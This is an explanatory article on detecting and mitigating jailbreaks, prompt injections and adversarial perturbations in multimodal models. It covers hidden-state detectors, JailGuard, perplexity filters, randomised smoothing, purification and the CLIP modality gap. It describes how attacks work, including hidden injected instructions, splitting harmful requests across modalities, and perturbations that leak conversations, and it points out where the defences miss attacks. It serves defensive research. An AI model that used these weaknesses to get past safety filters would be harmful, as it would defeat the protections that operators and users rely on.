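# Detecting and mitigating attacks on multimodal models in their shared representations

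## What does it mean to defend a model in its shared representation space?

Multimodal models are neural networks that accept more than one type of input, or modality, usually from among text, images, audio and video. A vision-language model takes text and images, while an omni-modal model takes text, images, audio and usually video. Most multimodal models have a large language model at their centre, which developers train to refuse harmful requests, such as for instructions to build a weapon. Attackers look for inputs that bypass this training, and every added modality gives them another channel to try.

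A multimodal model turns text, pictures and sound into lists of numbers, called vectors, which one network processes together. These vectors lie in a common space, called the shared representation space. A developer can defend each channel separately, with one filter for text, another for pictures and another for sound, or place a defence in the shared space, where it could in principle catch or blunt an attack from any channel. Whether this works in practice is an open question. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), still lists unified defences of this sort under future work.

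### The path of one request

Suppose a user uploads a photograph and types "How do I make this?" Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token in an embedding table that holds one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. The question yields perhaps six vectors, which are the same whether the photograph shows a loaf of bread or a bomb.

The photograph goes through more steps than the text, which *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes for LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The software crops the photograph to a square, resizes it and divides it into 576 patches, and an encoder computes a vector for each patch. LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder's vectors do not fit the language model's input, so another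 component, the projector, converts them. In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single learned matrix, W. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) writes the conversion as H = W·Z, where Z holds the encoder's vectors and H holds the converted vectors, which have the same length as the word embeddings. The model then joins the 576 image vectors with the 6 text vectors, and the backbone, which is the language model itself, receives a single sequence of 582 vectors.

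Models process sound the same way. In the omni-modal model Qwen2.5-Omni, the waveform becomes a series of acoustic frames, which an audio encoder and projector turn into vectors the same length as a word embedding. These vectors join the text in one sequence (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Curse*).

The backbone is a stack of layers. The vector it holds for one position in the sequence after a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. In every layer, a mechanism called attention assigns weights to other positions and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to each position's vector. The vector for "this" represents only a common English word at the bottom of the stack, but some layers later it can carry information about the object in the photograph. The layers that combine text and image information in this way are called fusion layers, though their boundaries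 aren't sharp.

In most of these models, a position can use information only from positions before it. If the photograph comes first, the hidden states at its 576 positions don't depend on the question, and only the text positions that follow can combine the two. Detectors therefore often read the last position, which can use information from the whole input. For *SALLIE*, a detector of attacks in text and images, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) compared this choice with averaging over all positions. The last position gave better detection in three of the four pairings of model and modality they tried.

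Newer models differ in the details. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that uses SigLIP-2 as its encoder and a small two-layer network as its projector, which compresses each 2×2 block of patch vectors into one. The model also gives the image a second path into the backbone by adding features from three intermediate levels of the encoder to the hidden states of the backbone's first three layers. Its developers adapted this technique from an earlier model called DeepStack.

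DeepStack-style models feed image features into the backbone both at its input and at deeper layers, which affects where a defence must look. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, recoloured one object in a photograph, fed the altered version to only the input or only the deeper layers, and asked for the object's colour. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of answers changed when only the deeper layers received the altered photograph, against 5% when only the input did. In two sizes of Qwen3-VL, altering the photograph at the input changed 65–74% of answers, and altering it at the deeper layers changed none. The experiment tested colours, not attacks, but it shows that in the original DeepStack model, a check limited to the vectors at the backbone's input would miss the image features that usually determined the answer when the two versions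 conflicted. Checking hidden states after the last layer that receives image features avoids this gap. Some recent models don't use DeepStack. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) explains that its model leaves the technique out because, when tried, it sped up training without meaningful gains on benchmarks.

A model has to learn in training to place a picture of a dog near the word "dog", because its architecture does not guarantee this. The Qwen team first trained only the projector, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned pictures and similar material. The encoder and the backbone stayed fixed, so the projector could succeed only by producing vectors that a network trained on text could already use. The team then trained all parts together on about a trillion tokens. Omni-modal models go through comparable stages for audio. The degree to which the space is shared can therefore vary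 between models and between layers, even when the vectors have the same number of dimensions.

### Where a defence can sit

*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks and defences by whether they act at the input, the encoder, the generative model or the output.

A defence on the raw input needs no access to the model's internals. In *DefenSee*, Wang, Fok and Thing (2025) transcribe variants of the image into words and check whether the image and text are consistent. They report that fewer than 1.70% of the attacks in one benchmark still succeeded against MiniGPT4, an early vision-language model. A developer can also retrain the encoder so that small changes to the pixels barely change its vectors. This makes the model harder to attack through images, but not through speech.

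A defence in the backbone can read the hidden states, usually with a probe (a small classifier that takes hidden states as input), or alter them. Both require access to the model's internals, which customers who use a commercial model through an API do not have. Azov and colleagues suggest that such customers could run a small open model in front of the commercial one as a guard, but they did not test the idea.

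An output filter checks the model's finished answer. When the answer is text, the filter can check it the same way regardless of the input's modality, which makes it a serious alternative to defenses inside the backbone. However, the filter can act only after the model has generated the answer, and an answer can look harmless while carrying out an attacker's instruction, for example by sending a file to the wrong address.

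### Threats, detection and mitigation

The simplest threat is an undisguised harmful request made in a modality other than text, such as speech or a photo of the written request. It succeeds only if the model's refusal training, which developers did mostly on text, fails to carry over to that modality.

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce what its safety training would have it refuse. Liu and colleagues describe the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker maximises the expected harmfulness of the output while keeping the visible toxicity of the input below some limit. Filters that look for offensive words or pictures do badly against such attacks because the attacker chooses inputs that will pass them.

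In a prompt injection, the user is typically innocent. The attacker hides instructions in content that the model processes on the user's behalf, such as a web page or a screenshot, to override what the user or operator asked for. These instructions can look harmless. Whether "Forward this message to the following address" is an attack depends on who wrote it and where it appears, so a detector trained to recognise dangerous topics may miss it.

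An adversarial perturbation is a small, optimised change to an input that alters the model's behaviour, often too faint for a person to notice. The term applies whatever the attacker's goal. In the work that Li and colleagues survey, perturbed images make a model repeat text of the attacker's choosing, bypass its safety training, leak a conversation or generate text without ending its answer. Perturbations suit images and sound best, because pixel values and amplitudes can vary almost continuously, while text can change only by whole tokens.

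These threats can also arise from inputs that are each harmless alone. "How do I make this?" is an innocent question, and a photograph of a bomb could illustrate a news story, but together they amount to a request for bomb-making instructions.

Defences can detect attacks, mitigate them, or both. A detector classifies an input without changing the model, and the operator decides whether to block the input, log it or pass it to a person. Mitigation changes what the model does. Developers can retrain the model, clean the input, or add a correction to the hidden states during processing (activation steering). The correction often follows a refusal direction, the difference between the model's average hidden states on harmful and on harmless requests. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines detection and mitigation by attaching small networks to the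 backbone, which use a hidden state to set the strength of the correction. Detectors raise false alarms, whereas poor mitigation makes the model refuse benign requests (over-refusal) or answer them worse.

### How researchers score a defence

Suppose researchers run a detector on 1,000 benign inputs and 100 attacks, and it flags 20 of the benign inputs and 80 of the attacks. Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of benign inputs that it flags, is 20/1,000, or 2%. It misses 20% of the attacks. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms in one number:

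F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of attacks flagged, FP is the number of benign inputs flagged, and FN is the number of attacks missed. The detector scores 160 / (160 + 20 + 20) = 0.80 out of a perfect score of 1.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that obtain a harmful answer, so it depends on the model as well as the detector. If 40 of 100 attacks succeed without a detector, the ASR is 40%. If a detector lets 20 of the 100 through and the model refuses 15 of those, five succeed and the ASR falls to 5%. Researchers commonly use another language model to judge which answers are harmful.

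F1 can mislead because it changes with the proportion of attacks among the inputs, and attacks may be rare in real traffic. If the same detector meets 100 attacks among 100,000 benign inputs, its FPR is still 2%, but it raises 2,000 false alarms and its F1 drops to about 0.07. Test sets with a high proportion of attacks raise F1 instead. Azov and colleagues used roughly 1,000 benign and 1,550 malicious examples, on which PIShield, an older text-only detector, reached an F1 of 0.70 while flagging practically every benign input. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of benign inputs passed, was 0.45, slightly worse than random guessing.

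Most detectors produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which an input counts as an attack. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more benign inputs. Azov and colleagues chose thresholds that flagged at most one in a thousand benign inputs in their validation data. On new test data, the false positive rate was 11% for images with Phi-3.5 and 6% for text with Gemma-3. A low false positive rate reported in a paper may therefore not hold for different traffic.

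### Four senses of "modality-agnostic"

Researchers use "modality-agnostic" loosely. Li and colleagues require that a defence make no fixed assumption about which modality carries the attack, and they say HiddenDetect, which monitors hidden states, meets this requirement. When Azov and colleagues compared it with other methods, HiddenDetect scored an F1 of 0.65 on text and 0.11 on images, and missed every visual jailbreak. They were testing a competitor's method, with thresholds they set themselves and visual jailbreaks from a single source, so the results may understate its performance. Even so, a method can evidently accept every modality and protect only one. It helps to separate four claims, each stronger than the one above it.

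| Sense | What must be the same for every modality | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same procedure | The steps of the method | Trained weights, settings and threshold |
| Same weights | Also the trained parameters or stored reference examples | The threshold, or the strength of a correction |
| Same threshold | Also the point at which the defence acts, or how strongly it acts | Nothing in use, though the developers may have trained on attacks in every modality |
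| Unseen modality | Everything, and the defence works on a modality for which it had no safety data | Nothing |

SALLIE shows that a defence can come close to satisfying one of the claims without satisfying the others. For each input, it takes the hidden state at the last position in a range of layers, finds the most similar stored examples in each layer, and averages the share of them that are malicious. The procedure is the same for text and images, and one pool holds the stored examples of both. This is close to using the same weights for both modalities, although the best version for Phi-3.5 uses different layers and different numbers of neighbours for each. The thresholds differ widely, since on Phi-3.5 the detector flags a text when the average share of malicious neighbours reaches 0.65 and an image when it reaches 0.06. Because the pool contains visual attacks, SALLIE does not claim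 to detect attacks in an unseen modality.

The results suggest that detection can depend heavily on the threshold. When Azov and colleagues chose a single group of image settings, including the threshold, for both Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5, image detection on Phi-3.5 had an F1 of 0.50. Recalibrating only the threshold for that model and modality raised F1 to 0.99. The hidden states already contained the information needed for detection, but a user without suitable images for calibration could not have used it.

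The claim that a defence works on an unseen modality is the hardest to support, because anyone who tunes a threshold on labelled spoken attacks has used safety data for speech. Keeping false alarms down requires only benign recordings, and some methods train on benign inputs alone. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) describes a detector that learns how a model's predictions from text alone, image alone and both together normally relate, and flags departures. The paper claims that the detector catches unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak, which is different from working on an unfamiliar modality, since the detector learned from both benign text and benign images.

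### Grounds for hope and for doubt

One argument for a single defence is that an operator cannot know in advance which modality an attacker will use. A check after fusion covers all of them, including combinations that separate filters never examine together. Li and colleagues add that stacking a filter for each modality scales badly and can damage the links between modalities that the model relies on, but they argue this from design and offer no experiment to support it.

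Chen and colleagues note that research on text jailbreaks is much more mature than research on audio. If a harmful request produces similar hidden states in every modality, a defence trained on text could protect the others with little additional data. Wang, Li and colleagues found some support for this in Qwen2.5-Omni. When they rendered written requests as images and video or converted them to speech, the hidden states in most layers had a cosine similarity above 0.85 to those for the text (1 means the same direction). When they instead used generated pictures of the subject matter, similarity fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 in the later layers.

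Using the hidden states also takes less computation, because the model produces them anyway. On texts of 1,000 tokens, SALLIE took between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds, depending on the backbone. JailGuard, which generates eight responses per input and compares them, took a median of about 12.9 seconds. The timings come from different machines, but the gap is too wide for hardware alone to explain.

However, the signal may be in different layers for different modalities. On Gemma-3, the best layers for SALLIE were in the first half of the model for text and the second half for images. Layer positions also may not transfer between models. *ReLoop-UME* (2026), a study of multimodal embeddings, points out that Qwen3.5-2B has 24 layers, 18 of which use a linear form of attention that needs less compute, while Qwen3-VL-2B has 28 layers and adds image features at several depths. Layers at the same relative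 depth may therefore function differently in the two models.

Wang, Li and colleagues measured refusal rates of about 97% for harmful requests in a single modality and below 80% when they split the same requests between two. The model's own safety behaviour weakens when modalities combine, and this happens in the layers where a shared defence would operate, which is a further reason for caution about such a defence.

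Relying on a single check also means that an attacker has only one defence to defeat. On Gemma-3, SALLIE caught nearly all the attacks in one collection of visual prompt injections but missed all 140 in another, and without a second filter those 140 would have reached the model. An attacker who knows about the check can search for such gaps, and Li and colleagues observe that many published defences have never been tested against attackers who adapt to them. Close alignment between modalities may even help these attackers, because the alignment that lets a defence transfer from text to speech could also let a text jailbreak transfer.

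## Why do defences built for text fail on images, and the reverse?

Most defences rely on some property of the inputs they protect. A method that depends on text being made of discrete tokens, or on pixel values being nearly continuous, often cannot run on the other modality. Converting text and images to vectors removes only part of this difference, and what remains also affects defences in the shared space.

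### Discrete text and near-continuous images

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000^20, or about 10^90, strings of 20 tokens. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel, and each is a whole number from 0 to 255. If an attacker can change each value by up to 8 in either direction, most values have 17 options, so the image has about 17^150,528, or 10^185,000, variants. A person would struggle to tell most of them from the original.

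Nobody can try even 10^90 strings, so the size of the space matters less than how an attacker can move through it. An attacker with the model's weights can compute a gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel value affects the output, and adjust all the values together. Rounding the adjusted values to whole levels loses little. For text, the gradient points towards a vector that belongs to no token, so the attacker has to try real tokens and keep those that help. Such attacks exist, but they are slower and tend to produce strings that look like gibberish.

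Text stays discrete after embedding, because no typed input can produce a vector between two entries of the embedding table. Image patches have no such table. A slight change in pixels slightly changes the encoder's output and the projected vector, which can land between word vectors or far from all of them. Images still cannot reach every point, because pixel values have limits and the encoder produces only certain outputs. A rule that admitted only vectors from the embedding table would reject every photograph while letting through every text attack. Adversarial training on embeddings, by contrast, prepares the model for word vectors that no user could type.

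Text and images differ most at the backbone's input, where text embeddings are discrete and image embeddings can vary almost continuously. Attention then mixes image information into the text positions that follow an image, so the hidden states at those positions can also vary almost continuously. A defence that needs discrete inputs therefore has to act on the text alone, before fusion.

### Perplexity filters

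A perplexity filter, one of the early defences against text jailbreaks, flags text that a language model finds improbable. For n tokens, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

If a model gives every token in a sentence a probability of 1/20, the sentence's perplexity is 20. For a string of gibberish whose tokens each have a probability of 1/5,000, it is 5,000. A perplexity filter is well suited to catching attacks that append an optimised string to a request, but it is weak against jailbreaks in fluent prose.

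Perplexity filters did badly in two later tests outside their intended use. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested a version that caught 99% of text attacks but also blocked 94% of benign texts. Azov and colleagues tested another version, which used probabilities from GPT-2. It missed 99% of text jailbreaks and 67% of text prompt injections, and flagged a third of benign texts. The jailbreaks in both tests were mostly readable templates and plainly worded requests, so neither result measures performance against gibberish. The opposite errors suggest that no single threshold separates readable attacks from ordinary writing.

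The method cannot work on images because a typical vision-language model predicts only text tokens. It assigns no probability to an image patch, and there is no finite list of possible patches to assign probabilities to. When Azov and colleagues ran the filter on the text that accompanied each image, it caught none of the visual attacks. A developer could train a separate model to estimate how probable an image is, but that would be a new detector with its own threshold.

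### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a mathematical guarantee against small changes to an input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proposed the standard version for classifiers in 2019. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common class. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy falls in the most common class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. No change to the original image can alter the result if its size is below the certified radius

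R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. The guarantee holds because noisy copies of an image and noisy copies of a slightly altered version come from almost the same distribution, so the vote cannot change much. The guarantee does not depend on how the attacker found the change.

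The certificate requires a measure of distance, which here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.32 covers a change of 82 levels to a single value, or about a fifth of a level to all 150,528 values. An attacker who changes every value by 8 levels makes a change of size 12.2, about 38 times the radius. The certificate is sound, but perturbations that people can barely see may lie far outside its radius.

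A vision-language model produces sentences, which are too varied to treat as classes. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* by having a second language model label each answer harmful or harmless. They kept the text fixed and added noise only to the image. With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A, and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In their tests on LLaVA 1.6, 100 noisy copies gave about half the radius that 10,000 gave, and took 2.8 seconds on four A100 processors, compared with about 1.6 seconds for a single answer. The proof still holds if the judging model makes mistakes, provided it errs equally often in both directions. A judge that regularly mistook one kind of harmful answer for a harmless one would make the certified radius too large.

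Smoothing could not certify one harmful prompt because the model usually complied with it even when the image carried only random noise. Smoothing guarantees that a decision is stable, so it cannot protect a model that already makes the wrong decision.

Gaussian noise has no direct counterpart in text. Adding 0.3 to token number 5,000 does not produce a token, and token 5,001 may be an unrelated word. Seferis and colleagues note that one could add the noise to the text's embeddings instead. The certified radius would then be a distance between embeddings, and if no other word's embedding lay within it, the certificate would cover only the original text.

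SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, adapts the idea by changing characters at random. It makes several altered copies of a prompt, collects the model's answers and follows the majority on whether to refuse. Its guarantee depends on an assumption about the attack, called k-instability, which is that the attack fails once k or more characters in the attacker's added string have changed. Suppose this makes each altered copy defeat the attack with probability a, independently of the others. With N copies, where N is odd, the chance that the majority defeats it is

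P = Σ C(N, t) aᵗ (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over all t above N/2

For a = 0.8 and seven copies, P is about 97%. The calculation is unreliable if the assumption fails, and a jailbreak in ordinary prose may still work despite many typing errors. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the best version of SmoothLLM caught 45% of text attacks. It did especially badly on prompt injections because it recognises a failed attack by words of refusal, and the answer to a prompt injection may contain none whether or not the attack works.

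Other text certificates drop the instability assumption and hold for any attack that changes at most a set number of tokens. This approach doesn't transfer well to images, because an adversarial perturbation can alter every value in an image slightly, and a certificate that limits the number of changed values would not cover such an attack. A limit on total distance, in turn, suits text poorly, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request.

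### Certifying text and images together

Certifying the image with Gaussian noise and the text with random token changes does not, in general, guarantee protection when an attacker changes both, as *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves. Each certificate assumes that the other input stays fixed. An image change just inside its certified radius may remove nearly all of the margin by which the correct decision wins, and a text change within its limit may do the same, so the two together can reverse the decision.

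Their proof uses the likelihood ratio γ, which compares how probable a given noisy sample is under the attacked input and under the original. If the noise in the two modalities is independent, then

log γ = log γ_text + log γ_image

The worst case consistent with the observed votes depends on a single threshold for this sum. Separate thresholds for the text and the image cannot reproduce it, because strong evidence in the text can offset weak evidence in the image. With text alone, γ takes a limited set of values, so the calculation moves in jumps. Adding Gaussian noise to the image fills the gaps, so exactly one threshold matches the observed votes, and a computer can find it quickly. The method then calculates how far the probability of a correct decision could fall under the attack.

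Delattre and colleagues applied the method to LLaVAGuard, a safety classifier for text and images, using memes whose picture and caption it classified as safe separately but unsafe together. The average guarantees below are for the 100 examples where at least one of the compared methods certified something.

| Method | Image radius | Tokens an attacker may append |
|---|---|---|
| Image smoothing only | 3.99 | 0 |
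| Text smoothing only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint smoothing | 3.76 (with one appended token) | 3.07 |

The joint guarantee is only slightly weaker than the separate ones, but it is small in absolute terms. Almost nothing could be certified once the attacker could append five tokens, and optimised attack strings often have about 20. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text, the guarantee covered an average of 0.33 changed tokens, compared with 1.02 for text smoothing alone. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two words is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe, or the reverse.

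The image radii are much larger than the earlier 0.32, partly because the decision rule differs. The smoothed classifier labels an input unsafe if more than about 5 in 100,000 of its noisy copies are classified as unsafe, so an attacker must get almost every copy classified as safe. In the earlier example, replacing a majority vote with this threshold raises the radius from 0.32 to 1.30 without changing the noise. However, a benign input is also labelled unsafe if more than that share of its copies are misclassified. Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, mainly because of the changes to the text.

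Full certification took about 500 seconds per input on an H100 processor, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. A quicker version took 44 seconds but gave smaller guarantees. Both are too slow for live conversation, although the method could be used to test a filter before release.

Other designs treat the modalities more alike. MMCert (2024) randomly keeps some of the basic elements of each input and discards the rest. Its guarantee holds only if an attacker changes a limited number of elements in each modality. When Delattre and colleagues tried a version of it on their memes, it certified none of them at any setting. Discarding parts at random tends to break the combination of picture and caption that makes a meme harmful. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) certifies a model's internal vectors rather than its final decision. This would bring smoothing closer to the shared representation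 space, but guaranteeing that the vectors stay close to their original values does not by itself ensure a safe answer.

### Purification and paraphrasing

Purification tries to remove the attack, whereas smoothing leaves it in place and takes a majority vote over altered copies of the input. Diffusion purification adds noise to an image, then removes it with a diffusion model trained to clean noisy images. The noise drowns out a faint adversarial perturbation, and the model restores the objects and shapes but not the perturbation. This depends on the harmful part of the image being small and the useful part large. It fails if the attacker writes the harmful request across the picture in plain letters, because a good denoiser preserves legible writing.

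CIDER, a detector from 2024, exposes perturbations by denoising the image with diffusion and checking how its similarity to the text changes. *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on six vision-language models, using only optimised images, the kind it was designed to detect. For one such attack, the average success rate fell from about 42% to 3%. But CIDER also blocked benign inputs, which made the models less useful. Qwen-VL's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, dropped from 0.49 to 0.29.

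Paraphrasing is the nearest text equivalent of denoising an image. A language model rewrites the prompt before the protected model receives it, which is likely to break up a string of optimised gibberish. But a paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a jailbreak that relies on a persuasive story survives, much as writing in a picture survives a denoiser. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing stopped only 33% of text attacks.

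The two methods fail on similar attacks, but they differ in how much they damage benign inputs. A picture of a dog with slight noise still shows a dog, so a denoiser can make small changes to an image without changing what it shows. Small changes to a prompt are riskier, because a misplaced "not" or a poor synonym may change what the user asked for. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing words with synonyms, or translating a prompt into another language and back, altered benign prompts enough to cause extra false alarms.

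### JailGuard

JailGuard, which Zhang and colleagues first described in 2023, is an early attempt to build a single detector for both text and images, and it doesn't use the model's hidden states. It assumes that attacks are more fragile than ordinary requests. Slightly altered versions of a request for a bread recipe should all yield bread recipes. But if a jailbreak depends on exact wording or a precise pattern of pixels, the model will refuse some altered versions and comply with others.

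The detector first makes eight altered versions of the input. For text, it inserts punctuation, inserts characters with extra weight on the sentences that contain the most repeated words, or translates the prompt and translates it back. For images, it rotates, blurs or reduces the number of colours. The protected model answers all eight, and software turns each answer into a vector and computes the cosine similarity between every pair. JailGuard divides each answer's similarities by their total, which gives a distribution Qᵢ, and compares every two distributions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

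D(Qᵢ ‖ Qⱼ) = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) log(Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k))

JailGuard flags the input if the divergence between any two answers reaches 0.02 for text or 0.025 for images, or if the model refuses all eight versions. For example, with only three answers, two might have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.5 to the third. The divergence between the two similar answers is about 0.001, but the divergence between either of them and the third is about 0.19. This exceeds both thresholds, so JailGuard flags the input.

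Zhang and colleagues report that JailGuard was 86.1% accurate on text and 82.9% on images, against 74.3% and 70.7% for the best of the other methods they tested. Their figures imply that it flagged about 14% of benign texts and 21% of benign images, which is too many for most products. The results may also be optimistic, because the team chose the alterations and thresholds using 70% of the same collection it then reported results on.

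Weng and colleagues later tested JailGuard using only image rotation and got less favourable results, with detection rates between 24% and 87% depending on the attack and the model. Detection was best on Qwen-VL, which resisted attacks best without any defence, and generally worst on LLaVA-1.5. They suggest that JailGuard depends on the safety training of the model it protects. This would fit its design, because a model that complies with all eight versions of an attack gives eight similar answers, which the detector treats as a sign of an ordinary request. JailGuard also reduced usefulness. The MM-Vet score of a small version of MiniGPT-4, the model on which Zhang and colleagues had developed the image detector, fell from 0.23 to 0.04.

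In the 2026 comparison by Azov and colleagues, JailGuard running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 12% of text jailbreaks, 80% of text injections, 61% of visual jailbreaks and 44% of visual injections. Azov and colleagues kept the thresholds that Zhang and colleagues had set for other models, so recalibration might improve these numbers. An injection written as a clear instruction may not be fragile. The same may be true of the visual jailbreaks in this test, which showed a harmful request in large letters on a plain background.

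JailGuard generates eight answers before the user receives one. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy did not drop significantly with four, and a server can generate the answers in parallel, which saves time but not computation. JailGuard can use the same procedure for text and images because it compares answers rather than inputs. The alterations and thresholds still differ, so it is modality-agnostic only in the weakest of the four senses set out earlier. Extending it to speech would require new alterations that change the sound without changing the request.

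### Early fusion: images as discrete codes

Some models remove the mismatch by making images discrete. In early-fusion models such as Chameleon, which Meta released in 2024, an image tokeniser divides the picture into regions and replaces each with the closest entry in a learned codebook. Chameleon represents an image as 1,024 codes from a codebook of 8,192 entries. The codes share a vocabulary with the text tokens, and the backbone learns to predict both. There are about 10^4,007 code sequences. That is far more than the number of short text prompts, but far fewer than the 10^185,000 slightly altered versions of one small photograph.

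Several text defences can also run on image codes. The backbone assigns a probability to each code, so a defence can compute an image's perplexity. It can also replace codes at random, as SmoothLLM does with characters, and certify that a decision holds when up to a given number of codes change. These defences may not work well, however. A perplexity filter might flag a harmless photo of a crowded street because its codes are hard to predict, and miss a picture of neatly printed harmful instructions because its codes are easy to predict.

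The attacker still controls the pixels. A perturbation too small to change any region's closest codebook entry has no effect, but a slightly larger one can switch many codes at once. A certificate that tolerates three changed codes is therefore of little use for determining how many pixels an attacker may alter. To get a guarantee about pixels, a developer would have to prove how many codes a given pixel change can switch, which depends on the tokeniser. Rounding to the nearest code also interrupts the gradient that attackers use to adjust pixels, but they can look for approximations that restore it. Seferis and colleagues point out that attackers have broken most defences that came without a proof.

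Many models also do not use early fusion. In those that keep an encoder and projector, such as Qwen3-VL, text defences that count or score tokens still cannot be used on images.

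## Can attacks be caught in embedding spaces that images and text share, such as CLIP's?

CLIP's image and text encoders turn each input into a single vector in the same space, which makes images and text easier to compare. LLaVA uses only the image encoder's patch vectors, so a detector that uses CLIP's shared space is a filter in front of the language model. It needs no access to that model, but it can catch only what CLIP's vectors represent. CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, which is too few for many jailbreaks.

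### Contrastive training

CLIP learned from about 400 million captioned images. Each training step uses a batch of N pairs, and the encoders' vectors are scaled to length 1. If xᵢ is the vector for image i and yⱼ the vector for caption j, then xᵢ·yⱼ is their cosine similarity. The loss for matching images to captions is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ/τ) ]

CLIP averages this loss with the same loss for matching captions to images. Lowering the loss pulls matched vectors together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. According to *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), CLIP learned τ during training, and its final value was 1/100.

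Suppose a batch has two pairs, a photo of a dog and a photo of a car, each with its caption. If each photo has a similarity of 0.26 to its own caption and 0.25 to the other, the loss is log(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.31. If training moves the similarities to 0.30 and 0.20, the loss falls to log(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.00005. Similarities of 1.0 and 0.9 would give the same loss, because it depends only on the difference between them. The encoders can therefore reach a very low loss without placing a photo and its caption close together.

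### The modality gap

Trained CLIP models place images and text in separate regions. Liang and colleagues called this the modality gap and measured it as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. For 5,000 captioned photos, the distance was 0.82, where the largest possible distance is 2.

They trace the gap to the encoders' random starting weights. An untrained network places nearly all its outputs in a narrow cone. In one untrained image network, pairs of outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Two encoders with different random weights start with separate cones, even if both process the same data, and contrastive training preserves the separation.

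Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, prove how this can happen when training starts from two tight, distant clusters. Training pulls each caption's vector toward its own image and pushes it away from the others. The push is strongest for the captions nearest the image cluster, so each cluster first flattens along the line between the two clusters. Once all captions share one coordinate along that line and all images share another, the pull and push along it cancel. Training continues to align the pairs in all other directions, leaving a constant gap at right angles to the variation within each modality.

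Other researchers disagree about the cause. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation that removed the separate cones and other suspected causes but still ended with a gap, which it attributes to contrastive training itself. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) traces the gap to captions that leave out most of what an image shows, which limits how closely images and captions can align. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including the temperature and insufficient training.

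The shape of the gap is less disputed. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) tested CLIP and SigLIP encoders on several datasets and found that one direction accounted for 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between the average image and text vectors. A vector's coordinate along this direction perfectly separated images from text.

The gap between image and text vectors can make a detector trained only on text miss harmful images. A linear detector gives a vector z the score w·z + b and flags it if the score is positive. Suppose each image's vector equals its caption's vector plus a constant gap g. The image's score is then the caption's score plus w·g. If harmful captions score about 0.1, harmless ones about −0.1, and w·g is −0.3, the detector misses every harmful image. If the gap were exactly at right angles to the variation in text, a component of w along g would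 not help separate harmful captions from harmless ones, so training could leave it out and the boundary could transfer to images. Chowers and colleagues found that real gaps are only approximately at right angles to that variation.

Detectors based on distance can instead flag harmless images. Suppose texts and images typically lie 0.7 from their own averages. With a gap of 0.82 between the two averages, images typically lie √(0.7² + 0.82²), or about 1.08, from the text average. A detector that accepts everything within 0.9 of the text average would accept most texts and flag most images, harmful or not.

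Subtracting each modality's average vector removes the constant part of the gap, and a developer can estimate the averages from benign images and texts alone. In Sharma and Saxena's tests, this raised CLIP-style image classification accuracy by 2.47 percentage points, while deleting the main gap direction and rescaling the vectors lowered it by 9.14 points. Chowers and colleagues found that moving the modalities together made classification steadier under random noise without lowering accuracy. Neither paper tested a detector of harmful content.

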